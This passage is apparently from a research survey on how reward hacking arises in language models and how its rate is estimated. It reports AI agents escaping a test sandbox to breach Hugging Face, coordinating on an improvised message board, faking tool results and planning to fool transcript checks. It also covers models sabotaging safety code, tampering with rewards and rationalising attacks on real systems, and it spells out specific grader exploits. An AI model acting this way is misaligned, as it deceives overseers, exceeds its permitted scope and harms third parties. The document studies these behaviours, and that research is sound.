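| 15 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻³ |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 |

The first estimate is about 100,000 times too low. The measured rate is also uncertain, since only two exploits appeared in about 10,000 attempts, but two are enough to make a true rate below about 0.002 percent unlikely. Even a rate of 0.002 percent would be thousands of times higher than the estimate.

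The early estimates are also unstable. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimate fell by a factor of 1,000 while the measured rate rose. Each of these estimates depended on one to ten successful exploits with very different weights.

From checkpoint 44 onwards, the estimates are within a factor of about six of the measured rates, although two of the estimates in the table exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability. By then the model was exploiting the checker in at least 6 percent of responses, so a developer could have found the exploit by reading a few dozen of them.

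The most encouraging result concerns four types of exploit that first appeared at checkpoint 25, where their estimated rate was 0.081 percent and their measured rate was 0.099 percent. The accuracy of the earlier estimates can't be checked, because they were all below about 0.08 percent, and a count of zero in 64 attempts at each of the 62 problems rules out only rates above that.

### Accidental and deliberate exploits

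EleutherAI found out why the early estimates were so low by reading the model's reasoning for exploits it had produced without a borrowed opening, and searching that reasoning for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass".

| Checkpoint | Exploits examined | No exploit-related word | Median position of the first such word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 75% | 98.9% of the way through |
| 15 | 56 | 62.5% | 74.0% |
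| 44 | 192 | 16.7% | 41.0% |

Most early exploits looked accidental. The model reasoned about the problem normally and then wrote code that happened to fool the checker. But the donor's reasoning often mentioned the exploit within the first four words. The proposal therefore sampled mostly deliberate exploits and almost never sampled the accidental ones, like the plain route in the example above, that made up most of the real rate.

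The four exploits at checkpoint 6 are very weak evidence, because three out of four is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 19 to 99 percent. They may also be only a subset, since the measured rate at that checkpoint implies around 30 exploits in 10,000 attempts. The difference between checkpoints 15 and 44 is much better supported. If the exploits were independent, the ranges would be about 49 to 75 percent at checkpoint 15 and 12 to 23 percent at checkpoint 44. Exploits of the same problem are probably similar, though, so the real uncertainty is larger.

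A word search is also a crude test of intent, because a model can plan to return whatever the checker will accept without using the word "exploit". In addition, the early exploits were of only a few types, while the types that appeared late were generally more complicated and presumably harder to find by accident. Some of the shift from accidental to deliberate may therefore reflect a change in which exploits the model was using, rather than in how it arrived at any one of them. Comparing checkpoints within a single type would separate the two effects.

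The biggest reservation is that the model learned by imitation. EleutherAI used supervised fine-tuning because it took fewer resources and was more predictable than reinforcement learning, so the model was never rewarded for an exploit it had found itself. If an accidental exploit passed the checker under GRPO, training would reinforce every token in the response, including earlier reasoning that showed no intent to exploit. The model could then learn to exploit the checker increasingly often while its reasoning still showed no such intent.

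Accidental exploits fit the rare-response explanation well. A model can sample an exploit before it has any plan to use one, and training can still reinforce that exploit. Stronger models sometimes plan their exploits openly, but a monitor that looks only for such plans would have missed most of the early exploits here.

### Predicting which exploits will spread

An estimate that is 100,000 times too low might still be useful if it rises before the exploit becomes common. EleutherAI tested this by fitting a line to the estimates from the first few checkpoints and using the line's slope to predict whether the rate of a type of exploit would ever exceed 10 percent.

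With a slightly later cut-off, the slopes perfectly separated the exploits that spread from those that didn't, giving an AUC of 1.00. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. Using openings written by Claude gave an AUC of only 0.52, and using the probability of example exploits with no reasoning gave 0.45.

The comparison was easy. All six positive cases came from the model trained on exploits, and most of the ten negative cases came from models trained on ordinary or unrelated data. So the test was mainly whether the slopes differed between a model that was learning to exploit checkers and models that weren't. Only two negative cases came from the exploit-trained model, and a random ranking would put both below all six positive cases about once in 28 tries.

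*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a harder test within training runs, which probes the model for signs that it has learned to exploit the proxy reward. Checkpoints with high probe scores that were still hacking less than 5 percent of the time had an average hacking rate of 37 percent after 20 more steps. Checkpoints with low scores that were already hacking 15 to 30 percent of the time reached only 25 percent. The current hacking rate can therefore be a poor predictor of the rate 20 steps later.

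### When one word marks the exploit

An exploit that always contains a particular token is much easier to measure. At each position in an ordinary response, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, including the ones it doesn't choose. Adding up the target token's probability at each position, stopping once it appears, gives an unbiased estimate of the chance that a response contains it. If the target token has a probability of 1 in 100 million at each of 50 positions, a single response gives an estimate of 1 in 2 million.

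Yang, Mittal and colleagues used this calculation to obtain reliable reference values for events as rare as one in a billion. In the keyword experiment, it would have given a far more precise initial rate for "Tuesday" than a count of one in 640 stories. For the empty-answer exploit, multiplying the probability of "Thought process:" by the probability of stopping there would have given the rate even if no empty answer had been sampled.

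Most coding exploits have no such marker, since a model can write a rigged test function in many different ways. For these, Yang, Mittal and colleagues train the proposal. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, adjusts a copy of the model to make the event more likely and penalizes the copy for moving away from the original. When the importance weights become too uneven, the method strengthens the penalty to keep the copy from producing the event in only one way.

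The tests mainly used single words in short texts, where the estimates could be checked. For words with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 10 million, 128 samples from a trained proposal gave estimates within a factor of about 15 of the truth 95 percent of the time. For words rarer than one in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as counting, even with training included. For texts that had to contain three given words in any order, it was at most 11 times as efficient, partly because the proposal had to cover every order.

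These tests used GPT-2 and the 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, and the researchers gave the method a training signal that showed how close each text was to the target. An accidental coding exploit may offer no such signal until the last few lines. The same difficulty could affect the method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), which devotes more samples to continuing the most informative partial responses instead of using a proposal.

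### Forecasting the most dangerous prompts

Once a model is released, it no longer changes as it did during training, but users rather than the developer choose the prompts, and there may be billions of them. Jones and colleagues use a much smaller test set to forecast how dangerous the worst of those prompts will be.

They first estimate each prompt's *elicitation probability* p, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt can have a small but measurable p even if the model has never misbehaved in response to it. They then convert p into a score,

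ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p. Extreme-value theory describes the largest values in big samples. For a broad class of distributions, the share S of prompts that score above ψ falls exponentially at the top of the range, so that

log S = aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line. The score that one prompt in n should exceed comes from setting S to 1/n:

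ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, 1 prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and 1 in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in prompts, from 100 to 1,000, multiplies the exponent by two thirds, from −6 to −4. If this trend continues, each further tenfold increase multiplies it by two thirds again. The worst prompt in 10,000 should then have a probability of about 0.2 percent, the worst in 100,000 about 1.7 percent, and the worst in a million about 6.5 percent. These estimates can be made even if the unwanted behaviour never appeared in the test.

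Many prompts with a low probability can also add up to a high risk. If the prompts have probabilities p₁ to pₙ and each gets one response, the rare-event formula becomes

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

In their main tests, Jones and colleagues asked Claude models from 2024 for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time, so given the average error, the other forecasts must often have been much further off. The forecast was too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the bell curve.

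Forecasts made from 1,000 prompts of the total risk across up to 500,000 prompts were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were not tested at anywhere near a billion prompts.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which a model can compute directly. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. In some cases, no test prompt had an elicitation probability above 50 percent, but a later prompt did. The forecast correctly predicted a maximum above 50 percent in three out of four such cases.

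### The risk of a single prompt

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance of any harmful response instead of using fixed sentences. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests when it always chose its most likely token. But when the researchers drew 10,000 responses to each request, it answered 74 percent of the requests harmfully at least once.

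To estimate each request's risk with fewer samples, they use importance sampling again. They sample from a version of the same model that is less likely to refuse, made by weakening a direction in its internal activations associated with refusal. To keep the importance weights moderate, they can mix the altered model's predictions with the original's, or switch to the original after the first few tokens. The best setting is the one whose outputs most resemble the original model's own harmful responses.

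With 500 to 1,000 samples, the estimates largely matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples. But the comparison left out requests that produced no harmful response in 10,000 tries, where an estimate would be most useful. By the 3/n rule, 10,000 clean responses rule out only risks above 0.03 percent. Angell and colleagues also report a risk of 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, an estimate that ordinary sampling could not check.

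Small changes in wording can greatly increase a request's risk. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request 25 times without trying to get around the safety training. The risk of one request to Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19 percent.

To get from single prompts to many, they use the distribution of estimated risks. The chance that at least one of n future prompts has a risk above some threshold τ is

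1 − P(risk ≤ τ)^n.

If 99.9 percent of prompts have a risk of at most 1 percent, the chance that 1,000 prompts include a riskier one is 63 percent. Unlike the fitted line of Jones and colleagues, this method can't extrapolate past the riskiest prompt in the test set. For any threshold above that prompt's risk, the forecast chance of finding a riskier prompt is zero, because every prompt in the test set falls below the threshold.

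The forecasts were accurate when the researchers randomly split 7,725 rewritten requests, using 30 percent for testing and 70 percent to represent future use. This was an easy test because the larger set was only 2.3 times the size of the smaller one, and nearly every request in the larger set had close paraphrases in the smaller one.

### When future prompts are different

Both methods assume that future prompts are independent draws from the same distribution as the test prompts. But real users change what they ask as models improve, and attackers look for prompts that the developer hasn't tried.

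A forecast can fail even if the distribution of prompts never changes. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a dangerous kind of prompt that makes up one in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none, while ten billion prompts in deployment would contain about a hundred. The line fitted to the test scores describes only the other kinds of prompt, so the forecast is too low.

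The forecast depends on the tail of the scores being straight. It is too low if the tail curves upwards and too high if the tail flattens out. Random variation in the few highest test scores adds a further error, which usually raises the forecast.

On real user prompts marked as toxic, the line underpredicted the highest probability of a reply that begins with an offensive word. This happened with all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In an example chosen because the error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was already too low by a factor of about 60.

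Schwarzer and Niekum reduce forecast errors by training the model until the forecast fits it. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks far less likely. On the toxic prompts, a milder version of the training reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

This turns the risk score into a training target, with the usual danger that the model will improve its score without reducing the risk. The score in the password game covered only the first token of the reply, so the model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. In a test with 8,064 longer replies, a version with 4 billion parameters leaked the password 388 times before training, 170 of them only after the first token. After training, it never leaked the password.

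## Exploits in the training and testing of frontier models

Most of the exploits so far came from small models, which usually had to find a flaw by chance before training could reinforce it. A more capable model can work out how its answer will be graded and look for a way around the grader, which makes long exploits far more likely. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps, and a model that isn't aiming for it has a 10 percent chance of taking each one. The chance of taking all ten is one in ten billion, so no realistic training run would sample the exploit. If the model is aiming for it and gets each step right 90 percent of the time, the chance rises to about 35 percent.

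OpenAI's alignment researchers call a model *reward-seeking* if it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model can exploit a flaw the first time it encounters it, before training has rewarded that exploit. The rare-response explanation might still account for how the model came to seek reward.

### Exploits supplied in advance

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They trained a model in coding environments from Anthropic's production training, each consisting of a task, the tools for doing it, and the code that scores the result. The model could cheat by ending the program with a success signal before any test ran, returning an object that counted as equal to anything, or altering the testing software so that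 it reported every test as passed.

The researchers told the model about these exploits, either through hints in the prompt or by first training it on synthetic documents. This raises the rate at which the model initially uses them, so the experiment tests what happens once a model knows an exploit and earns reward for using it, not whether sampling would have found the exploits unaided.

The model's behaviour in unrelated tests got worse at about the point in training when it learned to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, it considered harmful goals, cooperated with imagined bad actors and pretended to be aligned, although nobody had trained it to deceive. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time, for instance by writing a weaker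 tool for detecting misalignment. Further training on human feedback made it behave well in chat but not in programming tasks.

### Why permission reduced the spread

The most surprising result was that models whose training prompt strictly warned against reward hacking became far more misaligned than models whose prompt allowed it. Allowing it in the prompt is called inoculation prompting, which the forum post *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* explains as recasting a bad act as a benign one while the model learns it.

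To see how this could work, suppose a model acts as a rule-breaker in 1 percent of its responses and as a helpful assistant in the rest. Under a prompt that forbids cheating, the rule-breaker cheats half the time and the assistant once in a thousand responses. About 83 percent of the cheats then come from the rule-breaker, so rewarding them makes the model act as the rule-breaker more often. If the prompt allows cheating and both cheat half the time, only 1 percent of the cheats come from the rule-breaker. The model still learns to cheat, probably sooner, but training does little to make it a rule-breaker in general.

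Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main result with Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so honest solutions received little reward and exploits had a large advantage. They also put hints about the exploits in the prompt. Cheating reached nearly 100 percent in runs of just 24 steps, which would be very unlikely if the model almost never produced the exploit to begin with. Misalignment rose as cheating increased, but stayed low in runs where the model never learned to cheat. When the prompt called reward hacking acceptable, the model cheated but scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that had never learned to cheat.

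They then tried to give the model the same permission in advance, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model endorsed this view when questioned, even under pressure. But after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five. If the documents made no difference, all four scores would exceed the other five by chance only once in 126 times. A model's stated views on cheating are therefore a poor guide to what it will learn from being rewarded for it.

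Other replications gave less clear results. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, found low rates of misalignment on all but one of their tests. A prompt that asked the model to hack produced the highest average rate of misalignment, contrary to Anthropic's result, although the error bars were wide. The title of another post, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, suggests a related objection. Anthropic's documents and hints may have affected more than the initial rate of hacking, and a model that finds an exploit by itself may not become misaligned in the same way.

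### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known security flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a secret string called a flag. The agents were instructed to use only the specified flaw. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment.

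Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

The agents communicated by turning a shared internal service for installing software into a message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which the research organization METR carried out with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents got onto the internet and used exposed login credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to gain administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure. They also copied private data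 and code. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI ran the agents without the classifiers that block dangerous hacking in its public products, without the usual system prompts, and without a second model to review risky actions. In later experiments, the production prompt and agent software reduced the tendency to compromise infrastructure, in some cases by a factor of about 100 or more. The missing safeguards therefore affected what the agents tried to do as well as whether anything stopped them.

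### A check that did not exist

OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks online, but METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. An AI classifier was used to review the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 showed interest in solutions or other agents' records. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents and solutions or records as the main motive for about 30. METR did not check these classifications in detail, and the two motives often overlap.

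*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had developed a universal cheat for the test. They could use it to calculate the flag for any task, so they did not need to steal answers. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They spent days on ways to fool this check, including attempts to alter their own records.

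OpenAI was not running such a check, so an agent could have earned full marks by submitting the calculated flag. The agents passed over this exploit and based their plans on a scorer they had inferred from a paper. This behavior is hard to explain as a habit shaped by reward on this test, because training can reinforce only what the real score rewards.

Their reasoning also shows that many knew the attack was outside the task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent joined it. Ethical objections occasionally changed what agents did. One declined to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private data set. METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

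Some agents ran experiments that might destroy their own task so that other agents could learn about the scorer. An agent that cares only about its own score has no reason to do this unless it has already given up on the task, as some had. OpenAI suggests that the agents learned to work together during training in which they used an official collaboration tool.

### How one discovery reached hundreds of agents

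Chance still mattered, because the test involved tens of thousands of agents and only a few had to find each step. Two agents started message boards about five hours apart, and the second was apparently unaware of the first. One agent found the first working Hugging Face credentials and later the first way to read files on the company's servers.

These discoveries spread through messages between agents, without any training. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents were posting there. Once another agent had confirmed the method for reading files, the share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent within hours. Agents that would probably not have found the exploit themselves read about it and copied it, whereas in the earlier cases a rare exploit became common because selection or training favoured it.

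### Evidence that training played a part

OpenAI searched its training records for similar behaviour and found cases where the reward had encouraged it. One agent had to recreate a software library by comparing its own version's output with that of a hidden original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned the reward. Another had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but its interface had no way to set one. It explored its environment, took control of the machine and changed the time directly, which also earned a reward.

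OpenAI found that cheating increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident, and that probing of off-limits infrastructure increased over part of one run. The overall rate of unauthorized messages between agents stayed roughly constant, but more serious ones, such as those sharing data that other agents were not supposed to have, rose sharply. Improvised communication had appeared only in rare cases before training reinforced it, as the rare-response explanation predicts.

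The agents worked hard to disguise their actions but not their reasoning, even though a scorer that read their full transcripts could see both. This may be another effect of training. METR suggests that the agents may have learned during training that scorers ignore reasoning, since OpenAI tries not to train on it. They may also have got this idea from the ExploitGym paper.

Still, the evidence does not show how much of the attack resulted from training. The text of OpenAI's report gives no initial rates, so nobody outside the company can tell how rare these behaviours were at first. A model that becomes more persistent will also try more things, including forbidden ones, and agents with more room to reason were more likely to use the message board. OpenAI has not reported a second run without the flawed tasks, comparable to Countdown-Code's run with clean demonstrations. METR did not investigate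 how the behaviour arose in training because its agreement with OpenAI excluded that question.

The message board seems to have come more from a general inclination than from a memorized procedure. OpenAI had erased an earlier board on July 6, and the research model had trained while agents were using such boards. But the agent that founded the main board on July 8 spent about seven hours testing the service and working on its task before its reasoning mentioned that it could leave messages for other agents.

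### A model trained on flawed environments

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to a causal test. *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, by Anthropic's alignment researchers, reports it more fully. The researchers trained a large Claude model on 80 real environments that models had exploited in earlier training runs or that reviewers had found to be exploitable. They then put the model in simulated scenarios, some based on the Hugging Face incident, with another language model simulating the computer systems.

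The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated outside companies. It also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on making biological weapons when this would satisfy a grader. The same model before this training misbehaved less, as did several of Anthropic's public models. The comparison with the earlier version is good evidence that training on flawed environments can cause this kind of behaviour. It does not show that the same thing happened at OpenAI, where flawed environments were presumably a much smaller share of the training.

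The commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* reports that making a task impossible raised the model's cheating rate from 37 to 97 percent. The model behaved much more normally when nothing looked like a grader. An automated alignment audit missed the problem, and the model's overall score improved slightly, from 4.34 to 4.20 on a scale where lower is better.

The 80 environments presumably had many different flaws, so a habit of looking for flaws would have worked in all of them, unlike any single exploit. By the formula in *Wrong the Same Way*, a specific exploit spreads only if the share of tasks that accept it exceeds the model's pass rate. But a model that looks for a loophole and does the task as intended when it finds none loses almost no reward on sound tasks, so this habit can spread even if only a small share of tasks are flawed.

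By spring 2026, Anthropic was building environments for production training faster than it could vet them, and reward hacks and misconfigurations were "outpacing our ability to filter or fix them". In April, it froze changes to its environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of those environments for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms.

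Some of these problems had already spread beyond the environments where they began. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had started writing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had apparently learned to do this in environments where the prompt did mention one.

One comment on *Anthropic has some alignment problems* argues that developers don't need to fix every environment as long as attempts to cheat don't increase the model's reward on average. Suppose an attempt gains 1 point in 10 percent of environments and the developer catches it in the rest. A penalty of more than a ninth of a point for each caught attempt would then make cheating lose points on average. But this fails if the model learns which environments are vulnerable, which a capable model is more likely to do.

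### Telling a plan from a reinforced accident

A final transcript seldom shows whether an exploit began as an accident that training reinforced or as a plan the model formed during the task, but several other records could help determine this.

| Record | If training reinforced an accident | If the model planned it |
|---|---|---|
| Rate at successive points in training | Starts near zero and rises after rewarded examples | May be high the first time the model meets the flaw |
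| Reasoning before the exploit | At first, ordinary work on the task | Discusses the grader or the loophole |
| New attempts from a point before the exploit | At first, few repeat it | Many repeat it or try another route |
| New attempts with different information about the grader | Little change | Behaviour changes to suit the grader |

The two origins can also combine. Training may reinforce a few lucky exploits and leave the model with a habit of planning new ones. The early exploits would then look accidental and the later ones planned, much like the shift EleutherAI found in its model. Telling the two origins apart therefore requires records from throughout training.

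Reasoning is the easiest of these records to read, but it can be misleading. Anthropic learned this from four incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems during hacking tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. From the models' reasoning, Anthropic first concluded and reported that they had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation.

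In a later assessment, Anthropic reran Claude Mythos 5 from points within its transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real hardly changed the model's actions, and it stopped only when given unambiguous proof. Separate copies of the model that saw individual results from the incident without the earlier context were much more likely to recognize them as real. The model's stated belief that the systems were simulated therefore seems to have been partly an excuse for continuing.

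A single transcript can also make a model look safer than it is. In another of the incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack when it identified the systems as real. But when Anthropic reran it from points within the transcript, it kept attacking in most cases.

These incidents also show that an event can be rare because its circumstances are rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only the four incidents, which involved seven runs. But in a simulated hacking task whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, so the model's response to the circumstances of the incidents was probably common. Drawing more responses to ordinary prompts would not have revealed this behavior.

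Anthropic also searched its training records for the source of the biased reasoning but could not identify a single root cause. It found examples of the reasoning, but they did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the environments were not directly rewarding it. OpenAI, by contrast, reported that cheating and probing became more common during training.

The published reasoning from the Hugging Face incident is strong evidence of planning. The agents discussed the scorer, divided up the work and tested ways around the check they expected. The record has some gaps because about 7 percent of the transcripts contain tool results the agents faked, though METR found only small tests of this technique. METR also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the material.

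The public record does not show how these plans developed during training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's proposal that AI companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the motives behind the most serious ones. Running earlier versions of the research model on the same impossible tasks would show whether plans to cheat became more common as training rewarded them. METR could not run even the final version, because OpenAI had encrypted the model and withdrawn it from research use.

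## How often models cheat as they become more capable

The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on some of OpenAI's most capable models, but one incident can't show whether weaker models would have cheated less. To find out, researchers have to give different models the same opportunities to cheat and count how often each model does.

### The expectation in 2022

Before anyone had tested this with language-model agents, the best evidence came from simulations. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated environments: highway traffic, a government's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on these rewards by reinforcement learning and measured the true reward separately. To vary capability, they mainly changed the size of the agents'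 neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

Larger agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. True reward fell as agents grew with five of the nine proxies, and with four of those it fell abruptly once the network passed a certain size, because the agent switched to a different strategy. Pan and colleagues called these abrupt shifts phase transitions and warned that extrapolating from smaller agents would miss them.

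In one traffic example, the true goal was a short commute and the proxy reward was the cars' average speed. The agent controlled a car that had to merge into highway traffic. Small networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger ones stopped the car on the ramp and left it there. Suppose the 20 cars on the highway travel at 30 metres per second if the agent's car stays on the ramp, but all 21 cars travel at 28 if it merges. Stopping the car raises the average speed from 28 to about 28.6 (20 × 30/21), but that car never completes its commute.

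Greater capability did not always lower the true reward. As agents became more capable, the true reward fell with only one of the four proxies that measured the right things but gave them the wrong weights, and with four of the five that measured something else or covered too small an area. In Riverraid, where the true reward was points scored, the proxy rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger agents flew better, so they also scored more points. Nine cases are too few for a general rule, but in these the outcome depended on the flaw as well as on the agent.

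Pan and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more pronounced as models grew, unless developers took countermeasures. Their agents learned only from the flawed reward, whereas developers also train language models to follow instructions and, in some cases, not to cheat. A newer model may therefore be better than an older one at finding exploits but use fewer of them.

### Two models with the same base

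For language models, the closest thing to a controlled comparison is between models that share a base model but differ in their later training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks in four areas: building a data pipeline, searching server logs, speeding up code, and reconstructing records scattered across files. Each area has six steps, which the model carries out with a command line and Python. The system prompt doesn't mention cheating or oversight.

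The models used shortcuts that a careless set-up might leave open. One task is to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 instead listed the folder, found a file of answers meant for the grader, and copied them in two calls. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checks submissions and identified that it never loads the trained model. It then submitted an empty model file with invented scores.

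Thaman's software detects exploits by applying fixed rules to the log of each run's commands and file accesses. For example, reading the grader's files counts as an exploit even if the final answer is correct. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and found three false alarms. Another 50 unflagged runs contained no missed exploits, but by the 3/n rule, the miss rate could still be as high as about 6 percent, which is far higher than some models' exploit rates.

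DeepSeek-V3 used exploits 0.6 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 0.1 to 2.6 percent), and DeepSeek-R1-Zero used them 13.9 percent of the time (10.0 to 18.5 percent), so the gap is very unlikely to be chance. The two models share an architecture and the same initial training on text, but DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example responses and R1-Zero only by reinforcement learning.

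R1-Zero lacks V3's supervised training, so the two models differ in more than reinforcement learning. The gap in their exploit rates could mean that reinforcement learning taught R1-Zero to take shortcuts, that supervised training taught V3 to avoid them, or both. Thaman therefore describes the result as an association. Testing R1-Zero at several points during training would show whether its exploit rate rose.

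Thaman also reports that R1-Zero's rate was higher in all four areas, but those figures are less reliable. V3's rates by area range from 0.4 to 0.8 percent. The sample sizes Thaman describes would give each area fewer than 100 scored attempts per model, so a single exploit would put the rate above 1 percent. The area figures therefore can't simply be the share of those attempts that contained an exploit.

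Across all 13 models, task completion correlated only weakly with exploit rate (about 0.26). Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5 percent of the tasks and used no exploits, while o3 completed 87.9 percent and had an exploit rate of 11.8 percent.

Thaman points out that each developer's more reasoning-focused models had higher exploit rates. For OpenAI, the rate was 0.9 percent for GPT-4o and between 6.8 and 11.8 percent for the four reasoning models. For Anthropic, Thaman treats Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 3.9 percent, as the reasoning-focused model and Claude Sonnet 4.5, at zero, as the other. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 is newer and completed more tasks, so the pair could equally illustrate that exploits become rarer as models improve.

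Thaman made harder versions of these tasks, with more data, tighter limits and extra decoys but the same available exploits. Successful honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12, and exploit rates rose in all 13 models. Claude Opus 4.5 went from zero to 1.2 percent and R1-Zero from 13.9 to 22.3 percent. A more capable model may therefore cheat less on a fixed set of tasks simply because it can do more of them honestly.

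### Training on an incomplete reward

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested whether further reinforcement learning would correct a model's exploits. They trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on text versions of small grid puzzles. In two of the puzzles, the model receives an observed reward, while a hidden reward measures what the designers want.

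One of these is a boat race much like CoastRunners. The observed reward comes from entering arrow tiles in the right direction, and the hidden reward comes from completing laps. After training, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters moved back and forth over one arrow. They earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward of about zero, whereas completing laps would have earned about 50. In the other puzzle, Absent Supervisor, taking a shortcut lowers the observed reward only when a supervisor is present. The models learned to take the shortcut.

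Before training, the same models did badly on both measures and had no such gap between them, so training on the observed reward produced the gap. Çağatan and Zhao attribute it to a failure of exploration, because the models found the exploit immediately and never sampled the intended behaviour. This reverses the rare-response explanation, since here the exploit was common and the intended behaviour was rare. Prompts to explore, a longer record of past moves, separate credit for each step and a bonus for randomness all failed to help.

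However, better exploration might not have helped much. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a far larger model with no training on the boat race, completed laps and earned an observed reward of about 24, hardly more than the 22 from going back and forth. In Absent Supervisor, the shortcut earns more when the supervisor is away. Even a model that had tried every route would have had little or no incentive to choose the intended one. The reward used in training left out the goal, so it is unsurprising that reinforcement learning did not correct these failures.

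The effect of model size was mixed. In Absent Supervisor, two of the three 7-billion-parameter runs reached a hidden reward of about 10 and an observed reward of about 25. At 14 billion parameters, the figures were about 25 and 40. By these rounded figures, the gap between hidden and observed reward is 15 points at both sizes, although Çağatan and Zhao describe it as narrower in the larger model. The larger model gained more hidden reward, though its training stopped early for lack of budget. In the boat race, the larger model did no better than the smaller one.

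### Three surveys of recent models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where a model must break into a simulated system and find a hidden flag. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as using a shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules. Examples include searching the internet for solutions and attacking the computer that runs the test. A language model reviewed the transcripts and may have missed some cases, so AISI treats the figures as lower bounds.

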